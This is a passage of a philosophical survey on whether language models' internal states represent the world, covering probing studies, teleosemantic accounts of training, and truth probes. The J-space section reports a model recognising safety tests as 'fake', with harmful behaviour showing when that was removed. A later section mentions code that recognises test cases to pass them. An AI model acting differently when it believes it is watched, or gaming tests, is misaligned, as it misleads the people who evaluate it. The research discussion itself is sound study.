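| when songs, films and books came out | 0.89 |
| when news headlines appeared | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that the model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn the location of each country, which the model would not represent, and still score well by putting every French town in the middle of France and every Japanese town in the middle of Japan.

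To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on places in that country. They scored each place by the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The average was 7 per cent for countries included in training and 16 per cent for countries left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the figure from 26 to 43 per cent, which is not much better than guessing. For dates, leaving out a century raised it only from 11.5 to 11.9 per cent.

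Gurnee and Tegmark call the result for countries weak evidence that the model itself has learned coordinates, since the model could instead have features for larger regions that cross borders, such as "in the Alps" or "in West Africa". They also found individual neurons whose activity varies with latitude or with dates, and used simple interventions to argue that the model relies on these neurons.

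Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether models use their spatial representations, because critics had dismissed such findings as mere statistical correlation. They located spatial representations in two other models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and intervened on them. The interventions affected how well the models predicted the next word and performed a task that needs geographical information. This is evidence of use, which a probe alone cannot provide. The evidence would be stronger if shifting the representation of a city's location eastward made a model answer as if the city lay further east, just as altering the representation of a disc in Othello changes which moves the network treats as legal.

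### Good directions from a bad map

All these models are small or old by the standards of 2026. A more lasting problem is that a model can contain a lot of information about a domain without representing it coherently. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the models proposed was legal, and they usually found a valid route. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated the city as one fixed layout. For example, if two journeys to the same destination reach the same junction, a model should allow the same onward routes for both.

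The models often failed this test. The researchers reconstructed the street map that best fit the models' routes, and it included streets that do not exist and would have to pass over others. The failure mattered in practice, since the models could not complete many journeys when forced to take occasional detours.

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues reported a similar result for planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted a planet's next position very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on the planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found did not resemble Newton's law, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

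These results limit how much one can infer from the work on Othello and places, but they do not contradict it. A probe that reads a city's latitude from a model's activations tests one place at a time, not whether the model's information about thousands of places fits together or whether the model could use it to plan a route. On Shea's theory, a structural correspondence gives content only to the extent that the system's success depends on it. If a taxi model has mostly learned which turns usually follow others, it might represent a few junctions and their neighbours without representing the city.

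### Whether it could all be lookup

Some critics think that nothing in a language model represents anything. On their view, the model has memorised an enormous amount of text and looks up likely continuations, as if in a table with probabilities attached. Yetman argues that this explanation fails in some important cases and that representation is the only viable alternative. He counts a state as representing a feature if it meets four conditions:

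1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables behaviour related to the feature that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. The state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

He thinks these conditions are enough for representation but doubts that anyone can give a strict definition of it. He also leaves open whether a language model represents the world or only features of text.

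The Othello network is a good test of the lookup explanation. If there were five legal moves at each turn, there would be about 244 million ways to play the first twelve moves, and the network was trained on only 20 million games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. A table of these games would have no entries for games with the fourth opening, but in tests on games with all four openings, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

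Millière and Buckner report that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that is not in their training data. A more careful sceptic can accept this and say that the models only fill in gaps between familiar examples, and so fail when a task is really new. Showing that the models are not lookup tables does not refute this sceptic, who would expect the taxi model's trouble with detours. Yetman's argument is therefore more convincing when it rests on interventions than when it rests on ruling out lookup tables. With the interventions, it supports his conclusion, which is only that representations drive part of what language models do.

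### What a model is ready to say

More recent work studies larger models without choosing a property to look for in advance. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the model's score for each word it could produce, either next or later in the text. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "Paris" by 4 in a prompt about capitals and by nothing in three other prompts, but raises the score for "France" by 2 in all four. On average it adds 2 to "France" and 1 to "Paris", so the lens associates that direction more strongly with "France". (Formally, the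 lens averages the matrix of derivatives ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ, where h_ℓ is the model's state at layer ℓ and h_final its state at the last layer, and then applies the model's own rule for turning final states into word scores.)

When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other cases the lens picked out a bug in code, or the function of a protein from its sequence. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time, and the researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of states that such small combinations can form. According to Anthropic, the model can recall France's capital, currency or continent once "France" is active in the J-space.

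With the J-space suppressed, the model still produced fluent text but struggled with more complex reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses the J-space for such reasoning, and because the damage was selective, suppression is unlikely to have simply broken the model. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, apparently because the model had recognised a test. Removing them sometimes revealed harmful behaviour. If "fake" became active in a real situation and changed how the model acted, that would be a clear case of misrepresentation.

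The researchers describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although they have tried extending it to longer phrases. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Outsiders can check some of this because readings are available for open models. Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on one.

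The method also has a built-in bias, because it finds states by the words they make the model more likely to produce, so every state it finds is labelled with a word. The lens cannot show whether the state labelled "France" is about the country or only about the word.

### Whether models converge

One proposed answer compares models with each other. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one model learns from text and another from images, because they all approximate the same reality.

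The evidence comes from comparing similarities, as Abdou and colleagues did with colours. Suppose one model represents a dog as (1, 0) and a wolf as (0.8, 0.6), while another represents them as (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The numbers differ, but multiplying the corresponding numbers for dog and wolf and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.8 in both models. If the similarities match for most pairs of things, the two models are aligned. Huh and colleagues found that alignment grows as models get larger and do better on standard tests.

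Some of that growth may be an artefact. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, but a more modest agreement about local structure remained, which they call an Aristotelian view.

Landau and Keren argue that even genuine alignment would not settle what the models represent, because it does not solve the disjunction problem. If cows seen at night trigger HORSE in two women, their symbols are aligned whether both women are mistaken or neither is. Models that learn from similar data could also share its distortions. Alignment is some evidence that a structure does not depend on one network's design, but comparing models cannot show where they are all wrong. Landau and Keren suggest that to find such shared errors, researchers have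 to ask what job the activations do when a model performs a particular task, and what counts as doing it successfully.

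## What training makes a model's states represent, 2023 to 2026

If what a model's activations represent depends on the job they do, the obvious place to look for that job is the model's training, which preserved whatever helped the model to succeed. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of a language model's states can therefore be about the world. They set two conditions, both taken from teleosemantics:

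1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

### The world's imprint on text

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models easily meet the information condition. People write about things they have seen or heard of, so their writing carries information about those things. Even word order can carry information, since the verbs in "I came, I saw, I conquered" follow the order of the events. A model's links to the world pass through human writers, but many human links pass through other people too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because someone told them about it. Unlike people, a model depends on such indirect links for everything.

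Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" in a text is poor evidence that a coconut is near the writer. This matters if the information has to be that a coconut is present, as in the example of the woman whose symbol HORSE fires for horses and for cows at night. It matters less for lasting facts. If Canberra were on the coast, people would have written about its beaches, and a model trained on their writing would have different activations for "Canberra".

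### What fine-tuning selects

The selection condition is harder to meet because a model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model's states can acquire further functions that concern the world.

They think fine-tuning is the clearest case. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. An algorithm then makes the preferred answers more probable and the others less so, while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. States that help the model give accurate answers survive this process because of the information they carry, and an answer's accuracy depends on how the world is. The model may still make many mistakes, just as most sperm never fertilise an egg.

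An invented example shows how this differs from predicting text. Suppose people follow "the capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and with "Canberra", the correct answer, 40 per cent of the time. The table compares three models. The prediction loss, in bits, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so lower is better. The accuracy reward is 1 for answering "Canberra" and 0 for answering "Sydney".

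| Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Average prediction loss | Average accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.09 bits | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.99 bits | 0.99 |

The model that best predicts the text answers incorrectly more often than correctly, while the one that predicts it worst nearly always answers correctly.

We can also follow the individual steps of training. The model computes a score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the text continues with "Sydney" 60 per cent of the time and "Canberra" 40 per cent, and the model's probabilities already match. Each time the text continues with "Sydney", training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Each time it continues with "Canberra", training lowers the score for "Sydney" in proportion to 0.6. The average change is 0.6 ×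 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the score stays the same on average. Now suppose the model answers the question itself and is rewarded only for "Canberra". It gives that answer 40 per cent of the time, and each time a simple reinforcement algorithm raises the score for "Canberra" in proportion to 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The average change is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the score keeps rising until the model almost always answers "Canberra".

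Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure that doesn't explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply convincingly that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content and a complex system might do impressive things without any. But Grindrod's objection suggests another one. Fine-tuning mostly reuses states that pretraining produced, so it may seem to come too late to give those states a function. A teleosemanticist can reply that recent selection can give an old trait a new function, which is why a penguin's flippers are for swimming rather than flight. Similarly, a state that arose because it helped with prediction could acquire a new function if fine-tuning kept it because it helped with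 accuracy. This would apply only to subjects on which the judges cared about accuracy.

### What prediction alone might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining is sometimes enough. Suppose a text gives the capitals of 200 countries, each in the same 1,000 phrasings. A model could memorise all 200,000 sentences, or it could store the capitals and the phrasings separately, which takes only 1,200 items. A model with limited capacity predicts better if it stores them separately, so training favours states that track what the sentences are about.

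This argument shows that a model gains by storing something for each country, but not what the model stores. In the Australian example, the model could store the capital or the city that people tend to name. Suppose the 40 per cent of texts with "Canberra" are atlases and the other 60 per cent are careless posts. A model that could tell them apart would predict both perfectly, but it could do so by storing what each kind of writer says.

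Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves. They accept that games are a special case, because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal, and most text has no comparable rules.

They also mention that a model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, such as matching colour names with numerical colour codes. Success at this task depends on what the colours are like. They suggest that in such cases the model in effect selects among its activations as it runs. But the run does not change the model's weights, and the model gets no feedback on its answer, so it is hard to see how any state could persist because it had led to success.

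### Whether gradient descent is selection

In both stages, developers train a network by gradient descent. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would make the network's errors larger or smaller, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors.

Training does not look much like natural selection, which needs a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of offspring. There is only one network, and its weights leave no offspring. Gradient descent also depends on what would happen if a weight changed, while an organ's function depends on what earlier organs actually did. In pretraining, the right word comes from the text, whatever the model would have produced.

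Shea and Dretske, however, both allow functions to come from learning within a single animal. Shea requires only that past outcomes help explain why the system still behaves as it does. Reinforcement learning fits this well, since a model rewarded for answering "Canberra" becomes more likely to give that answer again. Pretraining fits less closely, but the network still has its weights because changes to them reduced its earlier errors. That seems enough for a function on Shea's theory, though perhaps not on a theory that requires copying.

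It is less clear which states have the functions. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks that describing a representation as "hooking onto" a thing makes reference look too simple. A model that distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas relies on a profile of descriptions and uses that it has learned from human language. Rhee argues that a model must spread each profile over many numbers that it may also use for other profiles. If so, gradient descent never acts on a "Paris state" alone. The abstract of a talk at Umeå University raises the same question of how to pick out the vehicles in a neural network. The talk starts with the simpler Word2Vec, an algorithm from 2013 that assigns a vector to each word. Experiments like McCoy and colleagues' suggest an answer. The researchers replaced one part of a network's state and got the effect they predicted, even though no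 single number stored that part. A part that can have its own effects can also help reduce errors.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises the more general difficulty that teleosemantics presupposes an organised system, because it explains the content of states that other parts of the system already use in an organised way. An untrained network has random weights, and its later layers are not yet set up to use what the earlier layers produce, so training has to shape both together. Teleosemantics can explain what the trained network's states represent and still leave open when in training they began to represent anything.

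Some readers think the selection condition is too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune ordinary controllers, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asked how a language model is different. A teleosemanticist could accept that a state of the controller represents the oven's temperature. William Ramsey would object that this state is only a link in a causal chain, like a rifle's firing pin. But that objection would not apply to a network that stores the positions of many discs and uses them together to find legal moves.

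### Networks that match by chance

A theory based on selection has to deal with an artificial version of Swampman. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random initial weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They conclude that its states refer to nothing, because it has no causal links to the world and no history that would make some of its outputs right and others wrong. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to change this.

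The claim about causal links is too strong once people use the network. If someone types a true sentence about a knife and a book, the network's activations will carry information about the sentence and so, indirectly, about the table. But the network lacks the history of selection.

In another of their examples, a model goes through pretraining only, but by luck ends up with the same weights as a model that has also had fine-tuning. They hold that its states have whatever content pretraining can give, but none that depends on fine-tuning. So two models could respond identically to every probe and every intervention and still differ in what their states represent. To determine that content, researchers would need to know how a model was trained as well as what its weights are. When a company runs a trained model on a thousand computers, the copies do not differ in content, because each has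 its weights as a result of the original's training and so shares the original's history.

### Warsaw, Kraków and the model's task

Williams starts from structural correspondence instead of information, but he reaches a similar view of fine-tuning. Relations among a model's activations may match relations among cities even if the model doesn't represent cities, so he asks whether the model exploits the match. His argument has three steps.

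The first concerns causal sensitivity, or whether the relations among the activations affect what the model does. A person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades could happen to mirror something outside the brain, but no process in the brain responds to those shades. For language models, Williams cites Merullo and colleagues, who found a vector that turns countries into their capitals. Adding it in new prompts sometimes produced the right capital, but often only raised the capital's rank among the possible next words. It had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This is some evidence that the model is sensitive to one relation among its activations, but researchers would have to test each of the others separately, such as how far apart two activations are.

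Next, Williams asks whether the match helps explain the model's success. The distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its own states, the asteroids would have nothing to do with whether the frog gets fed.

To apply this test, we need to know what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training history to decide which task it has. Pretraining compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, so it would not penalize a likely continuation for being false. Fine-tuning with human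 ratings, however, can select against an answer because it is false.

Williams leaves open whether a model with only pretraining can represent the world. Such a model might work out the real capital and then adjust its answer to suit the writer, who may be bad at geography, or it might go straight from one word to another.

He proposes an experiment to find out. The city that people mention most often with Australia is probably not its capital, and the same goes for Nigeria, whose largest city, Lagos, is not its capital. Researchers could adjust the activations in one layer to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics more closely, and see which change helps the model more. They would measure whether a model with only pretraining predicted the next word better, and whether a fine-tuned model gave more true answers.

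A closer match with geography could sometimes help a model more with predicting words. Suppose the model's later layers replace the real capital with a more famous city whenever the writer seems careless. If researchers put Sydney in the earlier layer as Australia's capital, the model would get atlases wrong. With Canberra there instead, it could predict both atlases and careless writing.

Chen, Gan and colleagues came close to this experiment in their work on spatial representations. When they pushed a model's activations for a city away from the city's true coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the country. Pushing them towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that the models had no fine-tuning with human feedback, so he thinks the researchers should have measured success by how probable an answer was rather than whether it was true. He also notes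 that they did not test whether changing the match with word statistics would have had a larger effect.

### Facts and what people believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is less favourable to the same kind of theory. It argues that current language models have serious trouble with the selection condition. According to the paper, a pretrained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgments of the model's answers.

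The example of the capital supports the conclusion about pretraining, since pretraining rewards the model for predicting what people write even when it is false. The conclusion about fine-tuning is more surprising, because the judges are supposed to reward the truth. Suppose they rate 1,000 answers from memory. They correctly accept 900 true answers, wrongly reject 50 true ones and wrongly accept 50 false ones. The reward matches what they believe in all 1,000 cases but the truth in only 900. When the woman's symbol HORSE fired for a cow, she did not get her ride, which was a reason to think that the symbol meant "horse". But a false answer that the judges believe gets the model the same reward as a true one. Williams's example has the same problem, since raters who haven't heard that the capital has moved will reward "Warsaw".

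This resembles the dispute about whether a frog's signal means food or something small and dark. But the frog's survival depended on the food as well as on its look, since a speck of dirt can look like a fly and still leave the frog hungry. For the model, the truth makes no further difference to the reward once the judges' beliefs are fixed. Neander held that a frog's visual system responds to light only as a means of responding to the object. Similarly, in fine-tuning, tracking the facts looks like a means of matching the judges' beliefs. So although Millikan and Neander disagree about the frog, the reasoning of both seems to favour human beliefs as what the model represents.

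In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière set such questions aside, calling worries about determinate content misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That attitude is reasonable for the frog, where little depends on which content we choose, but it is not enough for a language model, because whether the model represents the world depends on whether its states represent the facts or what people believe about them.

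A better reply on their behalf is that judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong about 5 per cent of the questions, and no two are wrong about the same ones. A model that tracked the facts would agree with every judge 95 per cent of the time, while a model that tracked one judge's beliefs would agree with each of the others only 90 per cent of the time. Training would therefore favour the facts over any one judge's beliefs. It would not favour the facts over what most judges believe, because the majority would be right about every question. The reward cannot distinguish the two, so a milder form of the indeterminacy remains. Where most judges share a misconception, training favours the misconception over the facts.

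Schoolchildren are in a similar position. A teacher rewards the answer "Canberra" because she believes it, but nobody infers that her pupil is thinking about her beliefs. One reason is that the pupil can act on what he has learned. If he flies to Canberra to visit Parliament, he will get there only if Parliament is in that city, whatever his teacher believes. If a model's training never included a test of this kind, the 2026 paper's verdict is hard to avoid.

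The paper also argues that, at least for understanding, a system can have abilities that concern the world without having states about the world. A model that represented only what people believe could still give travellers good directions, as long as those beliefs were mostly true.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant instead treats language models as models in the scientific sense, like a map or a set of equations, and argues that they represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed. This explains what people use a language model to represent, but leaves open whether particular activations inside it have content of their own.

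### Programs, tools and robots

Judges' beliefs matter less when a model's success depends on what happens in a computer or the physical world. Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it when a program passes a set of tests. If the program tries to read the first item of an empty list, it crashes, even if everyone who looked at it thought it was fine. A state that tracks whether the list will be empty can then survive training because it carries information about what happens when the computer runs the program, even though the model deals only in text.

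But the tests leave some questions open. Suppose the program has to give the number of days in February, and the tester forgot about leap years. Training will then reward programs that always answer 28. The model's states could acquire functions concerning how programs run, but what they represent about the calendar would still depend on the tester's beliefs. A model could also learn to recognise the particular cases a test uses and return the expected answers, and its success would then not depend on the calendar at all.

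Tools extend the range of facts that can matter in training. A model might be able to look up trains and buy tickets, and be rewarded in training only if the traveller arrives on time. If it mistakes the five o'clock train for the four o'clock train, the traveller will be late and the model will not be rewarded, even if the person rating the conversation made the same mistake. If the reward depended instead on whether the itinerary looked sensible to a judge, a judge who made that mistake could still reward the model. Access to a tool therefore changes what a model represents only if it affects which of the model's states training preserves.

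Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions and a robot carries them out, but the success or failure of those actions never changes the language model. They conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. Developers of later systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA start with models pretrained on language or images and train them further to control robots.

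Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post gives more weight to these systems than their paper did. It mentions Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train such models on images, language, movements and information about the position of the robot's own body. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some of the models' states persist because they help to choose actions that have the right effect on the world. How far this is true depends on what the training measures. If it rewards a robot for reproducing a person's recorded movements, the cup affects the reward only through those movements, much as the facts affect a chatbot's reward only through judges' beliefs. Rewarding the robot for lifting the cup would remove that intermediate step.

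Images can help a model without changing what it has to get right. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a network on both lists of moves and pictures of Othello boards. It performed better than networks trained on only one kind of input, and its internal representations were more robust to irrelevant changes. The pictures gave it more information about the board, but its task was still to predict the next move.

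### Which part of an agent represents

Many current systems combine one or more language models with tools, stored notes and code that runs between their steps. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of actions that extends over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways.

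Suppose an agent writes "the depot is in Kraków" in a file, reads the note a week later and sends a parcel there. If the depot is in Warsaw, the error in the note explains why the parcel goes to the wrong city. The note's words have a public meaning, but on a selection theory, whether the note also has content as part of the agent's memory depends on how the agent came to use it. If developers trained the model to write and read such notes, and rewarded it when parcels arrived, the practice of keeping notes persisted because the notes carried information about depots, and the memory would belong to the system that training shaped. If an engineer added the file after training and the model never changed in response to what happened to the parcels, the case would be more like SayCan. The model's states would keep whatever content they already had, and the note would get its content from the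 model and from the language it is written in.

### Contents without a name

Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that some of a model's states represent things people have no word for. Models learn in unusual ways and succeed by unusual standards, so they may sort things into categories that match no human concept, even if people wrote all the text they learned from. Asking whether the states represent the world or text assumes that people have a word for whatever they represent.

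The Othello network is already a mild example, since it recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, not whether it was black or white. People can easily understand "mine" and "yours", but other categories could be much stranger. A robot could have a state that becomes more active when a cup is heavy, slippery and near the edge of a table, with these factors weighted to best predict whether the robot will drop it. The nearest English description might be "likely to fall", but the state would be inactive for some cups that are likely to fall and active for some that are not.

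This makes errors harder to identify. If researchers label the state "slippery", they will count its response to a dry cup near an edge as an error, even though the state may be doing what training selected it to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should still distinguish content from mere correlation, explain mistakes, identify the vehicles and predict what interventions will do. Researchers could artificially increase the state while the robot held a light, dry cup in the middle of the table. If the robot then gripped harder and moved more slowly, as it does with cups it is about to drop, that would be evidence of what the state is for, even if researchers had no word for it yet.

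## From representing to believing, 2024 to 2026

A language model can represent a claim without believing it. If a user asks for a story in which Paris is in Australia, the model has to represent Paris as being there to write the story. A propositional probe might detect this representation, but that would not show that the model believes Paris is in Australia. A model can also represent a claim because it is quoting someone or explaining why the claim is wrong.

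Ramsey thought that believing something takes an attitude as well as connected names, and he explained the attitude by its causes and effects. To have beliefs, a language model would need something that separates the propositions it relies on from those it only represents. If a user is writing a story with the model in which Paris is in another country, and stops to ask which country to fly to for the Eiffel Tower, a model that believes Paris is in France should answer "France".

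### Four conditions for a belief

Ramsey measured a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would bet. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect its winnings and might not care about money if it could. But researchers can inspect and alter its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses when working out what to write. They set four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

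| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the state is mostly right about things the model should know | read the state for settled facts and count the errors |
| Coherence | the state respects logic and meaning | compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup", and each with its negation |
| Uniformity | the state works the same way for every subject | train a probe on sentences about cities and try it on sentences about numbers |
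| Use | the model relies on the state in producing its output | switch the state from "true" to "false" and see whether the model does worse |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help to explain why a model does well. But researchers can only test accuracy on undisputed facts, so a probe that seems to detect truth might instead be detecting what most Westerners believe or what can be checked online.

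Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities a model gives to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues built a probing method on this idea. Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many other properties of sentences are coherent in the same way, including being true in some imaginary world.

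If a state is uniform, a probe trained on known facts can reveal what the model believes about unsettled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, though no single state would mark them.

To illustrate how to test for use, they describe an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true and altered the activations that seemed to encode the answer. If the model systematically does worse after such changes, it was probably using those activations. Outside true-or-false questions, it is harder to define worse performance. A model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive both benefit from true beliefs, but they write opposite things. A full test for use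 therefore requires an assumption about the model's goals, just as Ramsey's formula about useful actions required an account of what the farmer wanted.

### Probes for truth

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy. The statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

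Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, help to explain the failure. They looked for two directions in a model's activations. One separates true statements from false ones. The other does the same for statements without "not" but is reversed for statements that contain it:

| Statement | Is it true? | Truth direction | Direction that "not" reverses |
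|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | no | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | no | − | + |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two could learn either direction. The second direction gives "Paris is not in France" the same sign as "Paris is in France", so it may reflect only that Paris and France are associated.

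Poulis and colleagues measured how often a probe scores a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements without "not" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both. At layer 7, the direction along which "not" swaps the positions of true and false statements explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the truth direction, which "not" does not reverse, explained about 10 per cent. By layer 12 each explained about a third, and in later layers the truth direction explained more.

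This suggests that the model first computes whether the city and the country match and only later factors in "not". Bürger and colleagues had earlier examined layer 12 and concluded that models keep both directions. Poulis and colleagues think the model is only partway through this computation at that layer.

The direction also depends on the task. For simple facts, probes succeed in early or middle layers. For sums, and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, they succeed only in later layers and generalise less well. Telling the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changes the direction. These results count against a single marker of truth that works everywhere. They fit a weaker uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein would accept, if researchers can predict which layer to read for each kind of sentence. The largest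 model in the study was Gemma-2-9b, and much larger models may represent truth differently.

Poulis and colleagues cite Schouten and colleagues (2025), who found that placing a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies the statement as true. A probe might therefore be detecting what is true according to the text so far. To check this, researchers could probe the supposed belief while the model writes the story about Paris. If the state represents "Paris is in Australia" as false throughout, it is tracking something other than what the story asserts.

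### A log of thoughts

A probe for truth would at best find only beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers asks for a record of all of a system's important attitudes, including its goals, suppositions and degrees of confidence. He calls this "thought logging". For a program playing chess, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgment with 0.8 confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win. It would then list the goal of making the move, and the move itself.

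The log could not be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most significant attitudes. He also distinguishes active judgments, which occur in a network's activations, from beliefs stored in its weights.

He thinks each current method supplies only part of such a log. Kevin Meng and colleagues located the layers in which a model seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and altered them so that it output "Rome" instead. The model's travel advice for seeing the tower also changed to flying to Rome, which looks like a change of belief. But the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles only one fact at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance.

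Probes must be trained on examples with known answers. Researchers can label the squares of an Othello board, but they have no independent list of a model's goals. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such labels. It is a second network that redescribes activations using a few active units out of many. In one study of Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of 34 million units were active at a time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. A list of active units might include one for the bridge and one for being closed, but researchers could not tell from the list whether the model judged that the bridge was closed, wanted it closed or was only supposing that it was.

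Many models write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer, and some of these sentences state goals. Chalmers warns that the written reasoning often misstates why the model gave its answer and leaves out much of what led to it.

Even with all these methods, a thought log would require a theory of what a given pattern of activity represents. Chalmers expects that theory to combine the information a state carries with how the system uses it. He does not claim that anyone has a complete version.

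### Representing and acting

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models already meet the main conditions that theories of representation impose. On their account, models have states that carry information about the world and affect what the models write. These states take part in reasoning that makes sense of the world, their structure mirrors that of things outside the model, and training selected them.

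Some of their evidence comes from the work on Othello, colours and places. They also describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1. Given examples labelled only with northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could also name southerly and westerly ones, and it adapted when the experimenters rotated the grids. Later, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse and found that features for the rhyming word were active before the model wrote the line.

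This is a strong case that models have internal states that do more than pass on their input, but a weaker case about what those states represent. A model can meet a condition drawn from Dretske's theory or from teleosemantics even if the whole theory doesn't imply that its states are about the world. For example, pretraining may select states that track only what people write.

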